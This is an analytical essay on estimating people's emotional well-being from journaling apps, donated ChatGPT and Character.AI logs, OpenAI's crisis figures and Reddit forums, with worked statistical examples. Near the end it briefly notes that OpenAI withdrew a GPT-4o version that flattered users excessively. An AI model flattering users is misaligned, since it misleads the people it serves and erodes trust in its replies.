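Tools that use language models to help people track their emotions are now common enough that *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026) surveys them. These apps may choose the day's question, reply to the entry, summarise it or rewrite it. The app then affects a person's well-being while also collecting the evidence about it.

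In one experiment, journalers were much happier after writing about gratitude than after writing about hurt feelings. Suppose an app's entries have an average mood score of 5.5 out of 10 after a neutral question and 6.5 after one about gratitude. If the app increases the share of gratitude questions from 10% to 50% and the rest are neutral, its average rises from 5.6 to 6.0. Some of that rise may reflect a real improvement in mood that lasts an hour or so, but it doesn't mean that users' lives have improved.

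Putting an emotion into words can also weaken it, according to research cited by Hayashi and colleagues. They suggest that a language model could help people write their entries so that fewer give up. This could well work, but model editing changes the emotional words that scorers rely on. If the app keeps only its own summary, researchers can score only what the model included.

When someone switches from a paper diary to an AI journaling app, their entries may change because they feel different, because they are answering different questions or because the model's wording influences theirs. To separate these causes, the app could begin each session with the same plain question and store the answer before the model replies. The first messages in the chatbot experiment suggest that such answers are comparable with unaided writing, at least for new users. After months of use, people may write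 in the model's style even before it replies. The app would also need to record every change to its prompts and model.

### From diarists to a population

No known collection of journals supports an estimate for a whole population. The people in these studies were service workers, participants in a health programme, employees of two companies and online workers paid for small tasks. Weighting can't make a sample of 11 electronics employees representative of Japan. Companies that make journaling apps hold far more text, but people may download these apps because they are struggling. The companies are also probably too small to fall under the EU's rules on data access.

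A more promising approach is to add an open question to a survey that already draws its respondents at random. Kjell and colleagues suggest that any survey could let people describe their state of mind freely, and their results indicate that ten words may be enough. Asking the same people each year would track individual change, as a diary does, in a sample that represents the country. However, some respondents will ask a chatbot to write the answer.

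## Chat logs

Few people keep a diary for months, but about half of American adults use chatbots, and the companies that run them store what people write. ChatGPT users can request their data from OpenAI, and the file they receive contains their prompts, the replies, the time of each message and the model that produced each reply. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected 300 of these files for *Bowling with ChatGPT*. They count conversations in turns, each made up of one prompt and its reply.

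### Two writers in one record

The user writes only one side of a chat log. If a user types "can't sleep again" and the chatbot replies "I'm so sorry, that sounds exhausting", only the first message is evidence of how the user feels. A mood index that averaged the whole conversation would count the chatbot's sympathy as part of the user's mood, and it would shift whenever the company changed the chatbot's tone.

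Users' own messages also contain much that isn't about them. People paste in emails that others wrote, ask for translations and write as characters in stories. They also describe friends and relatives, so a scorer may attribute a mother's depression to the son who is writing about her.

A chatbot's replies influence what the user writes about next. Karnam and colleagues had GPT-4o check, in conversations of more than one turn, whether each reply ended with a question or suggestion and whether the user took it up. Users took it up in 18% of turns and didn't in 25%. In the other 57%, the chatbot offered neither a question nor a suggestion.

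The chatbot's tone can also spread to the user, as it seems to have done in the experiment by Heffner and colleagues, but this doesn't always happen. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* that in their randomised trial, a voice chatbot with an engaging personality showed more signs of emotion than a neutral one, but its users showed no more than the neutral chatbot's users.

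The first message of each conversation is the cleanest evidence because the user writes it before seeing any reply. But using only first messages discards most of the data. Conversations in Karnam and colleagues' collection averaged six turns, so five out of six user messages would be lost. First messages are also often plain requests, and people may mention their feelings only later in the conversation.

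### What companies can see

Companies have the logs of all their users. In late 2024 OpenAI, with researchers from the MIT Media Lab, ran automatic classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations. The study, by Phang and colleagues, focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT. It compared a random sample of the feature's users with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

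A language model first classified whether a conversation touched on any of five themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. If it did, the model checked for related signs from a list of 20, such as a user seeking support. This saves computing, but each step can miss cases. If the first step catches 80% of the relevant conversations and the second catches 90% of the signs in those, together they catch 72%. Six of the 20 signs concerned only the chatbot's messages, such as calling the user "honey". Phang and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbot's personality can affect such results.

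Emotional conversations were concentrated in a small group. Of about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the majority triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, while a few triggered some classifiers in more than half of theirs. A change in such a small group may barely affect the average. If 1% of users became two points less happy on a scale from 0 to 10 and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.02 points.

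The researchers also followed power users over time. For most, the number of emotional signs stayed the same or fell as the weeks passed, but for a small group it rose. The researchers couldn't tell from the logs whether the chatbot or something else in these people's lives caused the changes.

Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 answers to a short survey, but they could match only about 400 people with enough English conversations. People who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect attachment to the chatbot, but not that they detect well-being, because the survey asked how people saw and used ChatGPT, not how their lives were going. The survey also appeared only on ChatGPT's website, whereas Advanced Voice Mode had at first been available only on phones.

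### A third of users and 2% of messages

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study of the consumer service up to July 2025, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found that relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. Games and role-play made up another 0.4%, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. These figures seem to conflict with a survey that Gawel describes, in which nearly a third of generative AI users had turned to it for emotional support or similar help.

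Requests for emotional support can make up a small share of messages even when a large share of users make them. Suppose 1,000 users each send 100 messages a month, and 300 of them each use six of those messages to talk about their troubles. Then 30% of users seek support, but only 1.8% of messages (1,800 of 100,000) are about it. The share of messages is a poor measure of how many people rely on a chatbot when they are upset, or how much it matters to them.

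The classifier also gives each message a single label, according to what the user wants. OpenAI's published instructions have separate labels for personal writing, how-to advice, and health and self-care. If a user asks for help with a letter to a sister after their father's funeral, the classifier would probably label the message as personal writing. The 1.9% therefore leaves out some messages from people in distress.

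### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of serious trouble in a given week.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

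For suicide, the share of users includes only people who showed explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes messages with implicit signs. Some people are counted in more than one row.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. If 0.15% of them still show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a typical week, that is more than 1.5 million people.

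The weekly figure also doesn't measure how many people are affected over a year. If the same people showed these signs every week, the share for the year would be 0.15%. If they were different people each week, it would be 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%. The actual share is somewhere between, and OpenAI could calculate it by counting each user once over the year.

These figures say nothing about whether ChatGPT causes crises, because people also have suicidal thoughts without chatbots.

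### Why rare events are hard to count

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. When a condition is rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose 0.1% of users are in crisis, and a classifier flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and leaves 99.5% of everyone else unflagged (its specificity). Out of a million users, it flags 900 of the 1,000 in crisis and 4,995 of the 999,000 who are not. That is 5,895 people, or 0.59% of users, and only 15% of them are in crisis. Using the flagged share to estimate the share of users in crisis would overstate it almost sixfold.

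The formula that corrects the share of machine-written text works here too. It subtracts the false positive rate from the flagged share and divides the result by the sensitivity minus the false positive rate. With the numbers above, this gives (0.5895% − 0.5%) ÷ (0.90 − 0.005) = 0.1%, which is correct. But the numerator is the difference between two similar numbers, so a slight error in the false positive rate can make the estimate very wrong. The table shows the estimates that the same 5,895 flags give under different assumptions.

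| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated share in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.5% | 0.10% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 0.11% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 0.21% |
| 90% | 99.4% | Below zero |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity either doubles the estimate or gives an impossible value, while a ten-point error in sensitivity hardly changes it.

Measuring specificity precisely enough requires checking a very large number of people. If experts examined 10,000 people who were not in crisis and the classifier had wrongly flagged 50 of them, the corrected estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.15 percentage points, more than the 0.1% being measured. Reducing the margin to 0.02 points would take about 600,000 people. Phang and colleagues checked each of their classifiers against a small set of examples.

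Checking the people the classifier flagged is more efficient. If clinicians read the conversations of 1,000 flagged users and found about 153 in crisis, then 15.3% of the 0.59%, or 0.09% of all users, would be both flagged and in crisis, with a margin of about 0.01 points. This is a reliable minimum, but it leaves out the people the classifier missed. In the example, 100 of the 994,105 unflagged users are in crisis, so clinicians would have to read about 10,000 people's conversations to find one. Reading conversations also intrudes on people's privacy. Phang and colleagues avoided this by having no human read the conversations they took from the platform.

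OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases, but its announcement doesn't include how many of its flags are correct or how many cases it misses. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether 0.15% is too high or too low.

Estimates of change over time are just as sensitive to the false positive rate. Suppose the true share of users in crisis stays at 0.1%, but people start using more dramatic slang and the false positive rate rises from 0.5% to 0.6%. The share of users flagged rises from 0.59% to 0.69%. A researcher who still assumes the old false positive rate would conclude that the share of users in crisis had doubled.

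False positives can also make heavy users look worse off than light users. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 10,000, each week it will wrongly flag about 0.5% of people who send 50 messages and 2% of people who send 200. Heavy users would seem four times as likely to be in crisis even if both groups were doing equally well. Phang and colleagues note a similar bias for long conversations and adjust for it in an appendix.

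### What outsiders can check

OpenAI has published the instructions for its classifiers, so anyone can run them on other text and compare the labels with human judgements to see what kinds of mistakes the classifiers make. Outsiders can't check the labels on the conversations behind the published figures in this way.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) gives monthly totals for what people use ChatGPT for, by topic, age group and type of first name. The October 2026 release is based on a million classified messages a month, up from 100,000 in the first release. For a category that makes up 1.9% of messages, the larger sample reduces the margin of sampling error from about 0.08 percentage points to 0.03, but it doesn't reduce classification error.

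The public files are too coarse for studying well-being. They divide messages into seven topics, and OpenAI's documentation for the first release groups relationships and personal reflection with greetings, chitchat, games and role-play under "Self-expression". If that topic grows, outsiders can't tell whether more people are confiding in ChatGPT or just making small talk or playing games with it.

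The totals do show how much ChatGPT's users have changed. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, compared the figures for July 2024 and September 2026:

| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From users with typically feminine first names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |
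| About work | 51.6% | 32.2% |

These changes would have shifted any index of the mood of ChatGPT messages. If messages about work scored half a point lower than others, the fall in their share would have raised the index by about 0.1 points even if nobody felt better.

OpenAI's totals exclude under-18s, business accounts, people who have deleted their accounts and people who have refused to let the company train on their data. People with something painful to discuss may be more likely to refuse, in which case the totals understate how common such conversations are.

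AI companies sometimes share information about chats with outside organisations. Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI systems, announced in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had given it anonymised insights into how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support. It used them to make simulated users more realistic, then tested how 77 versions of AI systems respond to people in crisis. These tests help judge the chatbots, but they don't measure how the chatbots' users are doing.

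### Public collections

Researchers without a company's cooperation can use conversations that people agreed to make public. WildChat, the best known of these collections, comes from a separate website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models. Users knew that others would see what they wrote, and people who know this may leave out their problems or make some up to see what the chatbot does.

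WildChat is very large, but it contains very little about each person. Karnam and colleagues compared their own collection, InVivoGPT, with WildChat and with 300 of WildChat's most active users, chosen at random from the 837 who had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

| Collection | People | Conversations | Turns | Turns per conversation | Average days of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
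| WildChat, everyone | 2.6 million | 4.7 million | 7.8 million | 1.7 | 2 |
| WildChat, committed users | 300 | 125,000 | 328,000 | 2.6 | 333 |
| InVivoGPT | 300 | 138,000 | 826,000 | 6.0 | 714 |

Nearly 95% of WildChat's users have only one conversation. They account for about half of all conversations, and the other 5% average around 17 each. Users with a single conversation can't be followed over time, so a monthly index from WildChat would mostly compare different people from month to month. It would also mix in a few very active accounts, which might belong to developers testing software.

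WildChat remains useful for testing methods, because anyone can download it, rescore it and find another team's mistakes. InVivoGPT's conversations are too private to share. Karnam and colleagues published their code, but they will delete the conversations within three years of finishing the project.

### Donated histories

Karnam and colleagues built InVivoGPT using the European data protection law that entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. They recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and paid them $5 for their conversations. About half lived in the United States and the rest in four European countries. Participants had written most of the messages before they heard of the study, so being observed couldn't have changed those messages.

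The 300 donors were committed users, each with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. Of these, 61% were men and only four people were 65 or older. Karnam and colleagues present their results as signs of broader trends and don't claim to have measured the population.

Health was the most common topic, with 10.1% of conversations, and mental health accounted for 5.7%. From GPT-3.5 to the later GPT-4o, the share of conversations about health rose by 33% and the share about mental health by 19%, while the share about programming fell by 52%. A topic's share can grow because other topics shrink. If 20 of 100 conversations are about programming and 5 are about mental health, halving the programming conversations raises the mental health share from 5% to 5.6%, an increase of 11%, even though the number of mental health conversations stays the same. So part of the 19% rise could come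 from people using other tools for programming.

Karnam and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether people were treating ChatGPT as an assistant, an adviser or a companion. From May 2024 to mid-2025, the share of participants with at least one companion-like turn in a month rose from about 40% to nearly 70%. This could happen just because people used ChatGPT more. If 1% of everyone's turns were companion-like, 39% of people with 50 turns a month would have at least one, as would 70% of people with 120.

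The average share of each person's turns is a better measure, and it rose from 5.7% to 9.1%. But GPT-4o judged these roles from the whole conversation, including ChatGPT's replies. Human-like behaviour, such as saying "I am glad", appeared in about 30% of ChatGPT's messages before mid-2024 and about 60% by the end of the period, while the share of users' messages that treated ChatGPT like a person stayed between 20% and 30%. Some of the apparent growth in companionship may therefore come from the change in ChatGPT's style. The researchers could have tested this by showing GPT-4o only the users' messages, as they did when they looked for personal information.

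The labels contain many errors. In a sample of 50 conversations, GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators on the relationship 72% of the time and on the topic 70% of the time. Errors at a constant rate would mostly make a trend harder to detect, but errors that depend on ChatGPT's style could create a false one.

InVivoGPT shows that committed users discuss a wider range of subjects with ChatGPT than they used to, including more sensitive ones. It can't show whether they feel better or worse, because the accompanying survey covered what they used chatbots for, not their well-being.

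### Matching logs with well-being answers

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026). Of these, 237 also donated their chat logs for an extra $20. The study measured well-being by averaging answers to six questions, on life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging.

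Estimates of how many people used the chatbot for companionship varied with the measure. Only 12% of people said companionship was their main reason for using the service, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Of the people who donated logs, 93% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship.

All three measures of companionship use were associated with lower well-being. The coefficients were −0.48 for people who named companionship as their main reason, −0.32 for people who described their chatbot as a companion and −0.27 for the share of companionship in the logs. The agreement between the measures suggests that the logs capture something real about the users. But unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so the results don't show that it made people unhappy.

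Role-play makes such logs hard to interpret. Users took part in romantic or intimate role-play in 68% of the donated sessions. One of the study supplement's examples of emotional and social support is a session in which the user asks a "wise and experienced being" for the strength to carry on a legacy in the middle of a conflict. The user is probably speaking as a character in a story, and the character's fear isn't evidence that the user is afraid.

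### Who donates

Just over a fifth of the people in the Character.AI study donated logs. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* reports that people with lower well-being were more likely to donate. Each extra point on the well-being scale multiplied the odds of donating by about 0.83, so a person three points below someone otherwise similar had about 1.8 times the odds. Single people and people who told chatbots more about themselves were also more likely to donate. An index built only from donated logs would therefore make Character.AI's users look less happy than they are.

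The supplement's text describes donors as using chatbots more intensively, but its table shows that intensive users were less likely to donate when other differences are held constant. This inconsistency matters because any effect of AI is likely to be largest among the most intensive users.

Donors chose which conversations to share and could remove sensitive passages, so the logs may be missing the most revealing parts. Donating required installing a browser extension, which probably put off people less comfortable with computers.

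Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for donation with a Heckman selection model, which consists of two equations. One predicts who donates, and the other predicts well-being. If something the researchers didn't measure affects both, the donors' well-being will be off on average by

ρ × σ × λ

where ρ is the correlation between the unexplained parts of the two equations, σ is the standard deviation of the unexplained part of well-being, and λ is a number that is larger for people who seemed unlikely to donate. The model calculates λ for each donor from the first equation, adds it to the second and estimates ρ × σ from the data.

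The correction works best when something affects whether people donate but not how they feel. For example, the researchers could have randomly offered some people $10 and others $30 to donate. In this study, the donation equation used only gender, age, relationship status and how long people had used the service, all of which are also in the well-being equation. So λ is only a nonlinear combination of variables already in that equation. The correction then depends almost entirely on the assumption that the unexplained parts follow a normal distribution, which the researchers can't check for people who didn't donate.

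The donors differed from the full sample in one result. Among everyone who answered the survey, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, with a coefficient of 0.27 to 0.29. Among the donors, the coefficient was −0.08, which could easily be chance. The donor sample may have been too small to detect the association, or the correction may not have removed the difference between donors and others.

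### When the model changes

A social media platform can change its rules or layout, but a chatbot company can switch its users to a different model overnight. Users may then write differently even if their lives haven't changed.

After GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, ChatGPT made more suggestions and people followed them more often. The share of conversations in which a user followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%. These conversations also became longer, which can shift an index that averages all of a user's messages. Suppose a user's first message scores 5.0 for mood and every later one scores 6.0 because the chatbot is encouraging. The average is 5.5 with two messages per conversation and 5.8 with five, even though the user starts every conversation in the same mood.

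The new model also made speaking to ChatGPT easier, and Karnam and colleagues suggest that this encouraged people to treat it as a companion. Companion-like turns made up 35.2% of spoken turns but only 13.7% of the rest. The researchers report an overall share of 14.2%, which implies that only about 2% of all turns were spoken. Spoken turns therefore raised the overall share by only about half a percentage point, so voice alone probably explains little of the growth in companionship.

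Safety updates can lower measures of emotional attachment whether or not users become less dependent. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT to encourage users who seemed attached to it to spend time with other people, and that it had begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models. If those users then wrote fewer affectionate messages, the company's estimate of emotional attachment would fall. They might have become less dependent, or they might have learned which messages led to replies they didn't want. Some may have moved to another chatbot, as people threatened to do in forum posts after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI cautions that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones.

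Researchers can see some of these changes in donated ChatGPT files, which record which model produced each reply. Zhang and colleagues had no such record for Character.AI. Their logs run from November 2022 to January 2025, and they couldn't find out whether the company changed its moderation or design in that time.

Most users get a new model at about the same time, so knowing the date of the switch isn't enough to separate its effect from those of other events that month. A company can give the model to a random half of its users first and compare the two halves. Outsiders can compare the first messages that the same people wrote just before and after the switch. First messages are better for this than whole conversations, but people who expect a friendlier reply may open with something more personal.

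Rescoring old conversations with a new classifier solves the problem of a changed scorer, but it doesn't help when the chatbot itself has changed. Researchers can't find out what people who wrote to a chatbot in 2023 would have written to a 2026 model.

Logs also begin on the day a person starts using a chatbot, so they don't show how that person was doing before. People disappear from the logs when they stop writing, whether because they feel better or because they feel worse and give up.

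## Forum posts about AI over time

Most chat logs are private, but people also discuss their chatbots on public forums, where researchers can read their past posts. Since these posts are about AI, researchers can count how often people mention a particular use, such as therapy or romance, without scoring anyone's mood.

Dai and colleagues studied r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum that opened the day after ChatGPT's release. They collected 137,154 posts by 89,346 people, dated December 2022 to November 2025. They left out deleted posts, posts of fewer than ten words and posts with fewer than two comments.

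### Finding the topics

Dai and colleagues did not decide in advance what to count. They used an OpenAI model to turn each post into an embedding, a long list of numbers in which posts with similar meanings get similar lists. Then they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a fixed set of ingredients:

embedding ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a₁₂₈d₁₂₈

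Each d is an ingredient available to every post, and each a is how much of it a particular post contains. The network was "sparse" because it could use only four of its 128 ingredients for any one post. This limit pushes it towards ingredients that recur in many posts, which usually correspond to recognisable topics. If someone wrote that a data leak might expose their talks with ChatGPT about a divorce, the network might rebuild the post from therapy, privacy and two other topics.

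The ingredients have no names, so GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, described each one by comparing posts that contained a lot of it with posts that contained none. The researchers dropped 42 topics, most of which were generic or about images and product releases. For the other 86, the same model judged three times whether each post fitted the topic, and the majority answer became the label.

The choice of an autoencoder made little difference. Two older methods, k-means clustering and principal component analysis, produced most of the same topics, including therapy.

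### Lines that bend at release dates

For each topic, Dai and colleagues calculated the share of each day's posts that carried its label and smoothed it over 30 days. They then fitted a line that could bend only on twelve dates when OpenAI released something important:

share on day t = b + g₁ × max(0, t − τ₁) + … + g₁₂ × max(0, t − τ₁₂)

Each τ is a release date, and each g is the change in the line's slope on that date. Before a release, the term for that release is zero. If a topic stayed at 0.7% of posts until GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024 and then climbed steadily to 3.0% by the end of November 2025, the g for GPT-4o would be about 0.12 percentage points a month and the other g's would be zero.

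To check whether a bend depended on a few posts, they redrew the posts at random 100 times and kept the bend only if it appeared in at least half of the redraws. The table gives the results for emotional topics.

| Topic | January 2023 | Later share | Upward bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or therapy | 0.7% | 3.0% (November 2025) | GPT-4o, May 2024 |
| Attachment or companionship | 0.6% | 3.8% (peak, April 2025) | GPT-4o, May 2024 |
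| AI consciousness | 1.5% | 2.8% (peak, April 2025) | Advanced Voice Mode, July 2024 |
| Giving ChatGPT a name | 0.5% | 1.4% (peak, April 2025) | None |
| Romantic relationships with AI | 0.4% | 0.9% (November 2025) | None |

The bend at GPT-4o appeared in 79 of the 100 redraws for therapy and 63 for attachment. Only 364 posts were about both topics, out of 2,253 about therapy and 2,926 about attachment.

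### Did GPT-4o cause the rise?

Fitting a line with bends at known events is a simplified form of interrupted time series analysis. In that design, researchers extend the trend from before an event and treat any departure from it as the event's effect. They must assume that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else relevant changed at about the same time. Dai and colleagues make no causal claim and note that product changes overlap. ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries details from one conversation to the next, arrived two weeks before GPT-4o. People may find it easier to confide in a chatbot that remembers what they have told it.

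The method also ties every trend to some release, because the fitted line starts flat and can bend only on a release date. The release dates on either side of GPT-4o's are 10 January and 30 July 2024, so a rise that began in late March or early June would probably appear as a bend in May. The redraws test whether the bend depends on particular posts, not whether its date is right. A stricter test would let the line bend on any day and check whether the best fit still bends in mid-May. Researchers could also look for the same bend in forums about chatbots that had no new model that month.

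In mid-2024 the forum changed its rules on people promoting their own projects, which may have reduced the number of other posts. But this doesn't explain the rise in therapy posts from 0.7% to 3.0%, which would have required about three-quarters of all other posts to disappear. Deleted posts could explain more of the rise. People may be especially likely to delete intimate posts, and they have had longer to delete the ones from 2023. If half of the therapy posts from January 2023 are missing, their true share that month was about 1.4%, and it then roughly doubled.

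### What people find worth posting

Posts about education fell from 5.1% to 1.2% of the forum's posts over the three years. Students still used ChatGPT, but using it for an essay was no longer news. Dai and colleagues interpret such changes as changes in "postworthiness", meaning what users think is worth telling others. Earlier research suggests that people post about things that are new or that stir strong feelings. Dai and colleagues mention another possible reason for the decline in posts about particular uses, which is that topics can move to their own forums.

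Therapy posts on r/ChatGPT may have become more common because people used ChatGPT for therapy more often, became more willing to admit it, or began to argue about it. In the donated chat histories that Karnam and colleagues studied, mental health's share of conversations rose by only 19% between GPT-3.5 and the later GPT-4o, while the share of therapy posts on r/ChatGPT more than quadrupled. The two groups of people differ, but the contrast suggests that posting about using ChatGPT for therapy grew much faster than the use itself. Attachment posts may have fallen after April 2025 partly because people could post instead on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum for people with AI partners that opened in the second half of 2024.

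The forum's users are younger and more often male than the population, and they change from day to day. About half of each day's posts come from people who have never posted there before, and the median user has posted once. The lines therefore can't show whether anyone became more attached to ChatGPT.

Even a real increase in therapy use could be beneficial or harmful. Excluding posts that were also about attachment, 20% of therapy posts described a personal experience of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Attachment posts did so less often (4.9%) and more often contained complaints that ChatGPT had recently got worse (6.6%, against 1.0% of therapy posts). A count of therapy posts combines posts by people who feel helped, feel worse or disapprove of the idea. The count is evidence that the subject matters to the forum's users, but much weaker evidence of harm or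 benefit.

### The week GPT-5 arrived

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Over the following week, r/ChatGPT received about 700 posts a day, compared with an average of 125 over the three years. Of the week's 4,898 posts, 1,332 complained about the new version, the removal of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 406 of these complaints (30.5%) involved emotional use. Dai and colleagues compare this with the roughly 2% of ChatGPT messages that OpenAI's researchers classified as emotional, and take the difference as some evidence of how much this use matters to people.

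Few messages are emotional, but nearly a third of users in the survey described by Gawel had turned to AI for support, so emotional use could appear in nearly a third of complaints without being overrepresented.

The definitions also differ. Only 164 of the 406 complaints were labeled as therapy or attachment. The researchers found the other 242 by looking for narrower themes, such as grief over lost conversations. The 164 make up 12% of all complaints, while the same two labels covered perhaps 5% or 6% of ordinary posts by 2025. On this comparison, emotional use was about twice as common among complaints as in the forum generally. Comparing 30.5% with 2% makes it seem fifteen times as common.

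The evidence about cause is better here than for the rise in 2024. The complaints came within days of the change, and in 552 posts the writers themselves named the cause, which was losing GPT-4o or control over the choice of model. The posts don't show how long the distress lasted or how many users were pleased or indifferent.

### A test that can run every day

Dai and colleagues also asked whether someone watching the forum could have noticed the trend at the time. Daily monitoring has a statistical problem. Someone who runs a new test every day, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm, will get a false alarm about every ten days. Their monitor, PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation), avoids this with a test that works like a series of bets. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and each day stakes some of it on the claim that a topic has become more common than a threshold,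 which they set 5% above the topic's past average:

new money = old money × (1 + stake × (today's share − threshold))

The stake is between 0 and 1 and depends on how earlier bets turned out. If the topic hasn't grown past the threshold, no way of choosing the stakes makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, there is then at most a 10% chance that the money ever reaches ten units, however long the betting continues. PuLSE raises an alert at ten units, so people can check it every day while the overall risk of a false alarm stays at or below 10%.

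The test is slow to detect small changes. Suppose a topic has averaged 5% of posts, which puts the threshold at 5.25%. If its share jumps to 8%, the money grows by at most 2.75% a day and takes at least 85 days to reach the ten units needed for an alert. If the share rises only to 5.5%, an alert takes more than two years.

Monitoring several topics requires a higher threshold for each one. With ten topics, each gets a tenth of the permitted risk, so its money has to reach 100 units. PuLSE tests whether its topics still describe new posts well, and learns a new set when they don't. It learned its first 64 topics from posts up to March 2023 and replaced them in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025.

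The table shows when PuLSE would have raised an alert if monitoring had begun as soon as it had learned each topic.

| Topic | Learned | Watching 1 topic | Watching 10 | Watching 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as therapist or confidant | April 2024 | 20 October 2024 | 14 November 2024 | 17 December 2024 |
| Gratitude toward ChatGPT | September 2023 | 25 October 2024 | 29 November 2024 | 5 January 2025 |
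| Medical and psychological advice | September 2023 | 19 December 2024 | 21 April 2025 | 30 May 2025 |
| AI consciousness | September 2023 | 1 February 2025 | 25 March 2025 | 7 May 2025 |

### How hindsight enters

Dai and colleagues ran PuLSE in 2026 on posts from years they had already studied, and they picked the therapy topic by hand, knowing what had happened. Someone choosing in April 2024 might have picked a different topic, and an alert about gratitude at almost the same time would probably have worried nobody. Monitoring all 64 topics removes the need to guess and delays the therapy alert only to 17 December, still four months before OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. But someone would then have had to decide which alerts mattered.

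The result also depended on when PuLSE relearned its topics. The therapy topic from March 2023 never triggered an alert, probably because it described later therapy posts poorly. The version that did trigger one dates from April 2024, a few weeks before GPT-4o was released. Without that update, the closest topic would have been medical and psychological advice, which triggered its alert weeks or months later. The model that named the topics came out in April 2025, so a real monitor in 2024 would have had to use an older one.

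Dai and colleagues say that the alert would have come months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the effect, but their own timeline weakens this claim. It includes OpenAI's August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, which discussed emotional reliance and described users whose language suggested a bond with the model. By late 2024, newspapers were also covering people who used chatbots as therapists. An alert in October would have added evidence that the practice was spreading on the forum, but it would not have been the first warning. Dai and colleagues conclude more broadly that people could, and perhaps should, have identified some of AI's effects on society sooner. The test supports the claim that people could have done so if they were already looking at emotional use.

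### Forums for AI companions

In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) searched 1.38 million posts from forums about AI partners and friends for people describing their own romance with an AI, and kept 3,292 written between 2017 and 2025. Each year, the odds that a post was mainly affectionate fell by 30%, while the odds that it was about a platform's rules and filters rose by 36%. The odds that it was about personal consequences, such as dependence or shame, rose by 20%.

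The fall in the share of affectionate posts doesn't necessarily mean that romances with AI became less happy. Five forums, all about Replika or Character.AI, supplied 93.6% of the posts, and the largest Character.AI forum opened only in 2022. If Character.AI users write fewer affectionate posts, their arrival alone could have lowered the share. People may also announce new relationships but post about settled ones only when an update breaks something. About 91% of users posted only once, so Chang and colleagues could not follow relationships over time. They also built their search from posts with phrases such as "deleted my Replika" and "I can't live without", which may favour dramatic stories.

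Studies that count benefits and harms find very different ratios of the two. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify 1,506 posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. The model labeled 25.4% of them as showing a clear net benefit to the writer's life and 3.0% as showing a clear net harm, a ratio of more than eight to one. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) started from 248,830 posts on seven forums, including r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, and extracted 11,245 benefits and 10,852 harms, a ratio of nearly one to one.

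Part of the gap comes from what the studies counted. A person who mentions feeling less lonely but losing sleep adds one benefit and one harm to the second count, but may count as a net benefit in the first. Emotional dependence or addiction appeared in 9.5% of the r/MyBoyfriendIsAI posts, three times the share with a net harm. The forums also differ. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI restricts who can take part, and its moderators aim to keep it supportive. Reddit's data service gave Pataranutaporn and colleagues only the posts ranked highest by members' votes. People whose AI relationship ended badly have little reason to stay in such a forum, and their posts may get few votes. The classification was also uncertain, because a second model's answers had an average correlation of only 0.52 with the first's.

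Agarwal and colleagues call the benefits and harms "perceived" because users reported them, and the signs of addiction "inferred" because the researchers interpreted users' stories and nobody made a diagnosis. Disruption to daily life appeared in 25% of posts about an AI "coach", which is more than the label might suggest, though people whose lives are already in disorder are the most likely to want a coach.

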